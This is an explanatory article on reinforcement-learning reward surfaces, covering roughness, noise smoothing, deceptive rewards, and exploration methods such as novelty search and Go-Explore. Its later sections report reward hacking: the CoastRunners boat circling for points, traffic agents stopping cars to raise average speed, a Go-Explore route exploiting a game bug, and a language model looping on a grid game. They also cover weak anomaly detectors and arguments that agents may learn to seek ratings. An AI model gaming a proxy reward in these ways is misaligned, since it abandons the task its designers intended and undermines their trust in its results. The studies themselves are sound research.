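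This surface has one spike. A chaotic system can have similar irregularities around many policies, which produces a fractal surface, one that remains rough however far a plot zooms in. Wang and colleagues prove that changing the parameters by a small distance δ changes the return by at most a constant times δ^p, where

p = −log γ / λ.

When p is below 1, the change divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, so the slope need not exist.

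They estimated p for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, by changing the policy's parameters at random and measuring how much the return varied. At γ = 0.9, the estimate was about 0.43, so making the parameter changes 100 times smaller reduced the variation in return by a factor of only about 7. For an ordinary pendulum, the estimate was 0.99, close to the value of 1 for a smooth surface. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return along the gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but highly irregular at 0.99.

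The theorem limits how rough the surface can be, but it doesn't prove that every chaotic task reaches this limit. For example, if the reward is the same everywhere, the surface is flat whatever the dynamics. Surfaces are differentiable when episodes have a fixed length and the dynamics and rewards are differentiable. Practical training often uses finite episodes, so a gradient may exist but change so quickly that it is useful only over tiny distances.

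The smooth plots of the humanoid robot don't necessarily contradict these results. Wang and colleagues removed the policy's randomness before measuring returns, and randomness smooths the surface.

### How noise moves the highest peak

A policy for a simulated robot often computes an average action μ and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The policy's value in a state is then an average over actions near μ:

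average value = E[Q(s, μ + σz)],

where z is a standard normal random number and Q(s, a) is the value of action a. This local average is smoother than Q, but its highest point may be somewhere else.

Suppose Q has a tall narrow peak with height 1 and width 0.1, and a low broad peak with height 0.6 and width 1, far from the first. If both have the shape of a bell curve and "width" means its standard deviation w, noise multiplies each height by w/√(w² + σ²):

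| Noise σ | Height of narrow peak | Height of broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Once the noise exceeds about 0.14, the broad peak is higher, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the wrong one. Reducing the noise later restores the original heights, but a policy already at the broad peak stays there. If the action had ten components and each peak had the same width in all of them, noise of only about 0.03 would reverse which peak is higher.

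But noise also makes the narrow peak easier to detect. At a distance of 1 from its top, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ without noise, which is far too small to follow, and about 0.11 with noise of 0.5.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that this averaging follows the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material, with the noise variance σ² in place of time. As σ² increases, ripples in Q fade the way temperature differences do, and the finest ripples disappear first. Evolution strategies, which add noise to a policy's parameters, smooth the reward surface in a similar way.

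The paper tests the trade-off by training Hopper to stand at four noise levels, with five runs at each. Training succeeded with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. It failed with σ = 0.005, where the surface remained too rough, and with σ = 5, where the noise smoothed away too much.

Training failed on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a small aircraft with propellers, even when it started from the best policy. The aircraft flips over unless its two propellers push equally hard, so the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the reward surface. Performance dropped after the first round of training and never recovered. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* attributes this to smoothing. But a step that was too large or a poor gradient estimate could also have pushed the policy off the spike, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

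Ahmed and colleagues found that the benefit of noise depends on the robot. They trained simple linear policies with different amounts of noise and evaluated them without noise. On Hopper and Walker2D, policies trained with more noise had final average returns 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best step size was also ten times larger at σ = 1. On HalfCheetah, all noise levels led to similar final returns. The comparison used only five runs per setting, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ratios.

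They also examined one poor Hopper policy in detail. Without noise, the surface curved downward in about 85% of the sampled directions, which suggested a local peak. With σ = 1, nearly all of this curvature disappeared, and the return rose steadily along a straight line from the poor policy to a much better one. They found such lines for several, but not all, pairs of policies on Hopper and Walker2D, and none on HalfCheetah.

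### What entropy bonuses remove and distort

Ahmed and colleagues tested an entropy bonus on a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They used exact gradients, which have no sampling error. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the worse reward, but none did when they added the bonus and gradually reduced it to zero.

The convergence proof by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires that the agent can start in any state, and this agent always started in the same corner.

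A bonus can also depend on the states the agent visits. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) compares the two kinds of bonus on a task in which a car starts on the higher of two valley floors and earns more on the lower one. The policy has only two parameters, one for how strongly the car steers towards the lower floor and one for the noise, so a two-dimensional plot shows the complete reward surface of this policy class.

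Without a bonus, the surface has peaks with returns of 71.8 and 62.2. With a bonus, the table gives the true return, excluding the bonus, at each peak of the modified objective:

| Bonus for variety in | Weight | Return at highest peak | Return at other peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Positions visited | 0.1 | 71.7 | none |
| Positions visited | 1 | 68.6 | none |
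| Actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | none |

The bonus for visiting varied positions, at a weight of 0.1, removes the bad peak with almost no loss of return. The bonus for varied actions removes it at only one of the weights tested, 0.5, and the remaining peak then has a return of 64.1, not much better than the bad peak's.

Bolland and colleagues use a theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues to argue that some such trade-off is unavoidable. A bonus that never changes the best policy in any task must leave the shape of the reward surface unchanged, so it can't remove a bad peak. The bonus for varied positions is also harder to use in large tasks than the bonus for varied actions, because the program has to estimate how often the agent visits each region.

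### Do large networks avoid bad peaks?

A common argument is that bad peaks hardly matter in large networks, because a surface must curve down in every direction at a peak. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one stationary point in 10³⁰ would be a peak. Nearly all the others would be saddles, where some direction still leads up. This calculation is only suggestive, because the curvatures in real networks aren't independent and good policies tend to have more directions that lead down.

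Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, provides some support. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Felix Draxler and others, who found that solutions that look isolated along the straight line between them are connected by other paths of nearly equal quality. This evidence concerns solutions that training had already found, so it doesn't prove that there are no bad ones. A plausible explanation is that a large network has enough parameters to improve its answer to one example without spoiling the others.

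*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a related result for reinforcement learning in a single state. If the noise is above zero and the network can adjust every component of the action independently, no policy is a strict local peak, because some small change to the average action or the noise always leaves the value at least as high. More parameters make this independence more likely. But the result doesn't extend to many states at once, because their gradients can cancel, as they did when two states shared one parameter.

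A larger network may reduce such conflicts, but it can't supply missing data. In supervised learning, the data set stays the same whatever the network predicts, and each example's label gives the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the policy, so extra parameters don't help with states the agent almost never reaches.

In the 5 × 5 grid, for example, the policy already had a separate score for every action in every square, so extra parameters could not have added new behaviour. A quarter of the runs still ended at the worse reward, even with exact gradients.

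Bolland and colleagues give an example where the reward surface has only one peak, but sampling can fail to show which direction leads up to it. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 15 tiles and gets a reward only at the right end. Its single parameter is the probability of trying to go right, and each attempt to move succeeds only 30% of the time. They estimated the gradient from eight episodes of 100 steps. When the probability of going right is low, the agent almost never reaches the reward, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

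Every policy earns the same reward on the states this agent usually sees, so its current policy appears optimal. Bolland and colleagues treat this as a form of local optimality that depends on the data. It can occur in a network of any size, even when there are no true peaks.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested the effect of depth, using networks of 2 to 16 layers in three environments. As networks got deeper, the peaks in the plots became sharper or their maximum reward fell, and often both. The plots show only a small number of random slices, and depth is only one way of adding parameters, but they give no sign that larger policy networks automatically have smoother reward surfaces.

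## A maze and Montezuma's Revenge: when following reward leads away from the goal

In the 15-tile corridor, the agent learned nothing about where to go until it reached the reward at the far end. A designer might therefore add a reward for getting closer to the goal. This works in a corridor, but in a maze the added reward can be deceptive, meaning that local improvements lead away from the best policy, as in the trap functions.

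### A dead end near the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested local search on a maze of this kind. A neural network steers a simulated robot. Six sensors measure the distance to obstacles, four show the rough direction of the goal, and the network's two outputs turn the robot and drive it. After a fixed time, the robot gets a reward equal to a constant minus its distance from the goal, so dead ends close to the goal are false peaks.

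NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, trains the networks. It starts with 250 very small networks and lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce, randomly changing the offspring's weights and occasionally adding units and connections.

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 10), and a wall blocks the direct route just beyond (0, 7). The open route first runs east. A robot that ends in the dead end at (1, 6) is 4.1 from the goal, while one that has followed the open route as far as (8, 0) is 12.8 away. Selection for closeness keeps the first robot and discards the second, even though small changes to the second are more likely to lead to a solution. Lehman and Stanley call intermediate behaviours like the second robot's stepping stones.

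Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards policies for behaving in new ways:

1. Run each policy and record a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what it did. In the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors, μ₁ to μₖ, among those of the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Calculate the novelty of the policy's descriptor x as the average distance to these neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
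4. Add the descriptor to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Let the policies with the highest novelty reproduce, and repeat until one reaches the goal.

The maze experiment uses the squared straight-line distance between the points where robots end. Suppose earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) near the start and at (0, 6), (0, 7) and (1, 7) in the dead end. With k = 3, a new robot that ends at (1, 6) has a novelty of 1.3 and one that ends at (8, 0) has a novelty of 59.3, so novelty search favours the second. As more robots end near (8, 0), that area becomes less novel and the search moves further along the route.

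Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. They also tested a version that selected networks at random:

| Selection for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the harder maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random. All three versions used the same algorithm and settings, so the difference came from the reward.

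The mazes are deceptive by design, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out, so these results don't show how often following an ordinary reward leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley also tried a more natural task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. A robot that falls forwards gains some distance, so falling further can be a false peak. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, while selecting for distance produced robots that walked 2.9 metres. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from selecting for distance walked 6.8 metres.

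### When novelty search gets lost

Novelty search doesn't have to try every possible network, because a huge number of different networks take the robot to the same place, and the walls limit where it can end. The search only has to cover the possible end positions, and the goal is one of them.

To test how much the walls matter, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze so that robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. A robot could count as novel by driving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze.

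Novelty search can also fail in enclosed mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved the most deceptive maze in 48 of 100 runs, while selecting for closeness to the goal never solved it. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, solved it in 67 runs.

Novelty search gives little reward for improving a solution it has already found, because a slightly better version of a familiar behaviour is hardly new. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its results with an ordinary objective. They also report a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but combining novelty with closeness to the goal found more exact ones. They expect novelty search to work poorly on tasks such as image classification, where nothing comparable to walls or physics limits the possible behaviours.

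### Keeping the best policy of each kind

MAP-Elites, the algorithm in Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), does use the reward, but only to compare policies that behave alike. The designer chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into niches, for example the squares of a grid laid over the maze. Each niche stores the best policy found so far with that behaviour, called its elite. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the procedure:

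1. Score some initial policies and place them in their niches.
2. Pick an elite at random and make a random change to a copy of it.
3. Run the new policy to find its niche and its score.
4. Store it if the niche is empty or its elite has a lower score. Otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

In the example, the robots at (1, 6) and (8, 0) fall in different niches. Robots in the dead end can't displace the elite at (8, 0), no matter how many there are or how close they get to the goal. The algorithm is also as likely to choose this elite as any other for its next random change. Simple hill climbing would reject a move from the dead end to (8, 0), but MAP-Elites keeps both policies and can continue from either.

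This protection applies only between niches. If two robots end in the same square, MAP-Elites discards the one with the lower score, even if it has learned a more useful way of steering. Smaller niches would reduce this risk but take longer to fill. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 niches and six give a million.

*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) identifies the large number of evaluations as the main weakness of MAP-Elites. The paper proposes reducing this number by exploiting elites' tendency to have similar parameters even when they behave differently.

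Researchers call methods of this kind quality-diversity algorithms because they look for policies that perform well and differ from one another. The variety can be useful in itself. For example, a damaged robot can switch to another stored way of walking.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge is hard

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of hazards and collects keys and treasure. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb up the other side. The player loses a life for many mistakes, and the score stays at zero until the player touches the key.

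Suppose the player had to make only 20 correct choices in a row, each among 8 actions. Random play would succeed about once in 8²⁰, or 10¹⁸, attempts. The real odds are better because many different sequences reach the key, but *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that rewards in this game can be hundreds of precise actions apart. It also reports that standard reinforcement learning agents scored 2,500 or less even after as many as 22 billion frames, and never completed the first level.

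Pitfall is also deceptive. It has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Standard agents learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start, because almost any attempt to explore lowers their score.

Before Go-Explore, the usual remedy was intrinsic motivation, a bonus for reaching states the agent had rarely visited. The best agents of this type averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, but none scored above zero on Pitfall under comparable test conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why such bonuses fail.

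Detachment means that the agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonus there, and then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a bonus, but the path to it no longer does. By then the network may also have forgotten how to follow that path.

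Derailment happens when an agent has found a promising place but fails to get back to it. Most agents explore by taking some random actions throughout the episode. If a route takes 100 precise actions and any error ruins the attempt, an agent with a 5% chance of error on each action completes the route only 0.6% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent then explores less once it arrives.

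### Returning first and then exploring

Go-Explore separates the return from the exploration. It groups similar game states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached. In the first version, two states belong to the same cell if their screens look identical after the program shrinks them to 11 × 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness. The program then repeats these steps:

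1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that seem promising, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell without any exploratory actions.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, together with the route to each. Replace a stored route if the new one has a higher score, or the same score with fewer steps.

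Like MAP-Elites, this procedure keeps the best result in each cell, but it extends a stored route instead of changing a policy and running it again from the start.

Suppose a route has five obstacles and random actions get past each one once in 1,000 tries. A player who starts from the beginning every time needs about 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, tries on average, while one who can return to the furthest point reached needs about 5 × 1,000 = 5,000. The reduction is smaller in practice because the program also explores from many cells that lead nowhere.

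In the version that restores saved game states, this phase produces lists of actions, which can fail when the game is randomly disturbed even slightly. A second phase therefore trains a neural network on the best routes. PPO starts near the end of a route, and once it can match the route's score from there, the starting point moves back a little. These are exploratory starts of the kind that Bhandari and Russo's theorem requires, and Go-Explore finds them without human help. The second phase succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single route, but in all five attempts with ten routes at once.

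Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, tested later versions with "sticky actions", which sometimes make the game repeat the previous action. The average scores were:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier agent | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
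| Go-Explore, game knowledge but no resets | 97,728 | 20,093 |

"Game knowledge" here means that cells are defined by the player's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys held. With this knowledge, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million points on that game.

Go-Explore's thorough search also found a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and keep collecting gems. In the 2019 experiments without game knowledge, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level, and in 51 of these the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. The researchers removed such routes before training the network.

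### What resetting the simulator adds

A simulator can save its exact state and restore it later, so Go-Explore can return to a cell without replaying the stored actions that led there. This makes derailment impossible and, in the 2019 version, cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

The version of Go-Explore without resets trains a policy to travel to a chosen cell by following the stored sequence of cells that led there. With the same kind of game knowledge, it scored about one eighteenth as much as the version with resets on Montezuma's Revenge, and about one fifth as much on Pitfall. These gaps don't isolate the effect of resets, because the two versions also train their final policies differently and scores without resets were still rising when training stopped. Resets also don't fully explain Go-Explore's success, since the version without them still scored 97,728 points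 on Montezuma's Revenge, far above the best earlier agent.

The travelling policy can also explore after it arrives. When given new goals, it eventually discovered over four times as many cells as random actions did, probably because it only has to learn how to pass each kind of obstacle once.

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether resets are fair in a benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that many practical systems train in simulators, which allow resets, and that what matters is whether the final policy copes with randomness. But a robot learning in a real building can't return instantly to an earlier moment. In some tasks a policy can't return reliably either. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions guarantees a hand with two aces.

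Resets also helped in a simulated robotics task, where an arm had to place an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. PPO never found the reward in a billion frames. An agent with a bonus for reaching new cells also failed, though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

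### Other agents on hard-exploration games

Agent57, which appeared shortly before the 2020 version of Go-Explore, also outperformed average humans on every game in the Atari benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57's tests were easier because they were mostly deterministic, and that Go-Explore scored higher on most of the games they compared.

Bonuses for surprise have had mixed results. The 2023 survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* finds that agents rewarded for prediction errors generally score poorly on Montezuma's Revenge. LWM was an exception, presumably because it learned a better representation of the game. Rewarding prediction errors also attracts agents to anything random, since it stays unpredictable however often they see it.

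*Int-HRL* uses recordings of where human players looked to identify important objects on the screen, then trains the agent to reach them as subgoals. The method also worked on two other exploration games, Venture and Hero, where collecting items or rescuing miners provides similar subgoals.

### Two goals for a simulated ant

The simulated robot's policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, which has a single centre. In *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out that when a reward has two peaks, the policy gradient can move this centre to the lower peak, even if the distribution covers both. A multimodal policy, which can represent several separate behaviours, could instead shift probability directly from one peak to the other, as the hedging policy can with its probability for each holding.

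Huang and colleagues build such a policy by drawing a random number or category at the start of each episode and giving it to the network as an extra input. Different values can then lead the policy to take different routes, following each one consistently to its end.

*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) tests multimodal policies in a maze with two goals. The agent is a simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", with eight joints. The goal on the right is easy to find, while the one at the top left takes longer to reach but gives a higher reward. Agents tend to find the nearer goal first and then concentrate on it.

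Some of the agents tested used diffusion models, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Such a model can represent several distinct actions in the same state, but these agents also settled on a single goal. Once a route has earned a reward, the estimated values of its actions rise, and training makes the agent take that route more often and the alternatives less often.

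The paper's own method, DDiffPG, tries to prevent this:

1. A bonus for unfamiliar states encourages the ant to keep exploring, even after it has found a goal.
2. A clustering algorithm groups successful routes by the similarity of their paths, without needing to know how many groups there are.
3. Each group gets its own estimate Q of how good actions are. The program improves stored actions by small steps uphill on that estimate, a ← a + η∇ₐQ(s, a).
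4. The diffusion policy learns to reproduce the improved actions from a batch that contains examples from every group.

A success on one route therefore doesn't make actions on another look worse, and no group disappears from the training data just because its reward is lower. As in MAP-Elites, policies compete mainly within their own group.

DDiffPG learned routes to both goals, while the ordinary agents and the other diffusion agents learned at most one. These agents had the same exploration bonus, so the bonus was not enough to keep them out of the trap. Huang and colleagues' method also found the better goal but couldn't reach it consistently.

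It is less clear how much reward DDiffPG gained. The paper lists TD3, a standard agent, with a success rate of 75% and an average episode length of 36 steps. If a quarter of TD3's episodes had run to the 500-step limit, the average would be at least 125, so "success" may mean something other than reaching either goal. The paper also doesn't give the sizes of the two rewards. DDiffPG's episodes averaged 67 steps. If it visited both goals equally often and reached the nearer one as quickly as TD3, the farther one took about 98 steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the farther reward would have to be about 1.9 times the nearer one to be worth more at the start of an episode.

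An agent can also learn both routes and still take the worse one. DDiffPG gives the policy an extra input that identifies the route, so the user can select the one with the highest estimated return. In a separate test, the researchers placed random obstacles in a maze and had a simple planner switch routes whenever the ant stopped moving for ten steps. The ant reached a goal every time, while the other agents did so at most half the time. DDiffPG took about five times as long to train as TD3.

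### Deciding what counts as different

Novelty search, MAP-Elites, Go-Explore and DDiffPG all need a way to tell when two behaviours are different. Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of behaviour descriptor matters by changing it in the harder maze. A more detailed descriptor did little harm. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently when they recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, or 400 numbers in all. They suggest that starting with small networks helped, because the search then produced simple behaviours before complicated ones.

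Much coarser descriptors also worked. The researchers divided the maze into grids of 24 different sizes and recorded only the square where the robot ended. All but four of the 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as many evaluations as recording exact positions did.

Novelty search did much worse when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. In the earlier example, the dead end at (0, 7) and a point at (3, 10) on the other side of the wall are both 3 units from the goal. Once many robots have reached the dead end, reaching the other point no longer counts as new, even though it requires a different route. A grid of 16 squares gives less detail than an exact distance, but it separates places that are far apart.

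Go-Explore faces a similar choice in how it groups screens into cells. The archive becomes too large if every screen is its own cell, but the program never finds anything new if all screens share one. The 2020 version automatically adjusts the size and brightness levels of the shrunken screens, aiming for a target number of cells with screens spread evenly among them. This needs no knowledge of a particular game, but it assumes that screens that look alike represent similar situations. Replacing these cells with ones based on position, room, level and keys raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold, partly because the program was given the knowledge that position and keys matter in this game.

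DDiffPG finds its groups automatically, but the researchers chose what it compares. In the mazes, it compares routes by the ant's two-dimensional position, with a distance threshold set separately for each maze. This separates a route to the left from a route to the right but, as the paper acknowledges, would not separate two ways of walking along the same route. A slow gait that could later become a fast one would therefore have no group of its own to protect it.

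## A racing boat and later agents: high-reward policies the designers did not want

Novelty search, Go-Explore and similar methods help an agent leave a low peak for a higher one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the reward measures. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

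Circling forever earned the boat more points than any boat can get by completing the course normally, so in terms of the proxy reward it is not like a climber stuck on a foothill. It still fails completely at the intended task, because it never finishes the course. DeepMind (2020) goes a little further and describes circling as the optimal policy for this reward. OpenAI's comparison shows only that circling beats racing, and some other policy could score higher still.

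Points along the way are a form of reward shaping, extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal. DeepMind notes that shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, apart from terms for the first and last states, so the route between them adds nothing. If γ = 1 and Φ is the distance covered along the course, a boat that circles back to where it started gets no net reward from shaping.

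### Two surfaces for one boat

Suppose a simplified boat repeatedly chooses between the course and a lagoon, and picks the lagoon with probability p each time. Choosing the lagoon twice in a row earns 6 points. Choosing the course twice in a row earns 2 points and completes one leg of the race. Switching earns nothing. For each pair of successive choices, the averages are

proxy reward: 6p² + 2(1 − p)²

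intended reward, in legs completed: (1 − p)².

| p | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 0 |

The proxy surface has a low peak at p = 0, where the boat always races, and a high one at p = 1, where it always circles. The valley between them is at p = 0.25. The intended surface has a single peak, at p = 0. Gradient ascent on the proxy from p = 0.2 therefore stops at p = 0, which is the lower peak of the proxy surface but the best policy for the designers.

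The usual remedies for getting stuck on low peaks make the outcome worse here. From a uniformly random start, gradient ascent finds a policy that races the boat 25% of the time. If the designers run it five times and keep the highest-scoring policy, they end up with one that races only 0.1% of the time.

Correcting the reward afterwards may not help quickly either. The slope of the intended surface is −2(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1 and only −0.02 at p = 0.99. A boat that has learned to circle almost never chooses the course twice in a row, so it gets almost no evidence that racing is now rewarded.

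Some loops are poor peaks on both the observed reward surface and the intended one. Boat Race is a small grid game in which an agent should travel around a circuit, but gets reward for stepping on arrow tiles. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave it to language models as text, without explaining the goal or training them on the game. GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the observed reward and 12.7 on the hidden reward that measures the intended behaviour, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.1 and 48.4. The paper presents the loop as reward hacking, but unlike the CoastRunners boat, GPT-5-mini could have improved its observed reward by doing what the designers wanted.

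### Stronger optimisation and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents get better at optimising a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured what they called the true reward, which represented the designers' intentions. With five of the proxies, larger networks ended with lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

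In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short average journey times, while the proxy reward used average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to other traffic, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp.

An example with ten cars shows why this raises average speed. If all ten travel at 25 metres per second after merging, the average is 25. If one stops on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 30, the average is 27, although the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

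The simplified boat suggests how a gradual increase in capability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the network can only express values of p up to some limit c, and training always finds the highest proxy reward within that range. While c is below 0.5, the best choice is p = 0. Once c passes 0.5, the best choice jumps to p = c, and the intended reward falls from 1 to 0.25 while the proxy reward stays at about 2. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the proxy reward also rose quickly at the transition.

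Network size affects both the search and the policy class, so the comparison doesn't show whether small networks failed to find the exploit or couldn't represent it. Pan and colleagues therefore varied other factors too. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, but later the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same, and giving the COVID agent better infection data had a similar but smaller effect. These last two results show that more capable agents can do worse on the true reward, but they don't show that the agents do so by reaching a higher proxy reward.

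Whether a policy counts as a failure also depends on the choice of true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more than smaller ones did, but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected costs. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

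A proxy can agree with the true reward on most observed behaviour and still favour a policy the designers did not want. Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. In the boat example, both rewards fall as p rises from 0 to 0.25 and move in opposite directions only above 0.25, so data from boats that mostly race would make the proxy look reliable.

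Watching for unusual behaviour was not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, and each detector they reported did little better than guessing on at least one task.

### Does a trained agent seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that it is generally wrong to describe agents trained by policy gradient as wanting reward, as in saying that the CoastRunners boat wanted points. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect ordinary training to produce agents that care mainly about reward.

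He first argues that each training update strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded behaviour. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens things like recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no reward has strengthened pressing it.

Turner then points out that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy assume agents explore far more than real ones do. A method that passes the value of every distant reward back through the states in between would send an agent across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

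He also answers the objection that training selects agents with high reward, arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes exactly when an agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents score the same whether they seek reward, the goal or red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

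Finally, he expects that an agent will care about rubbish before it understands the button. The agent would then avoid pressing the button, because pressing it would retrain the agent to care about pressing buttons.

The first step is close to the policy-gradient formula, in which behaviour that never occurs contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. But actions share the network's weights, so strengthening one can also make others more likely, including some that the agent has never tried. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the essay's statement that policy gradient always reinforces the computations that led to the reward.

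The point about exploration is well supported, since even Agarwal and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes exact gradients and some chance of starting in each state. A trained agent therefore may not reach the highest reward, but it can still settle on behaviour its designers did not intend, as the agent in CoastRunners did.

Whether agents come to seek reward is a separate question. Two policies that behave identically in training have the same height on the reward surface even if their motives differ, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Turner's example of the red goal depends on such a tie.

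In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the tie won't last. Once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will favour the first strategy over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that small differences between the reward and the task are hard to avoid. For example, when people rate an agent's work, the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest.

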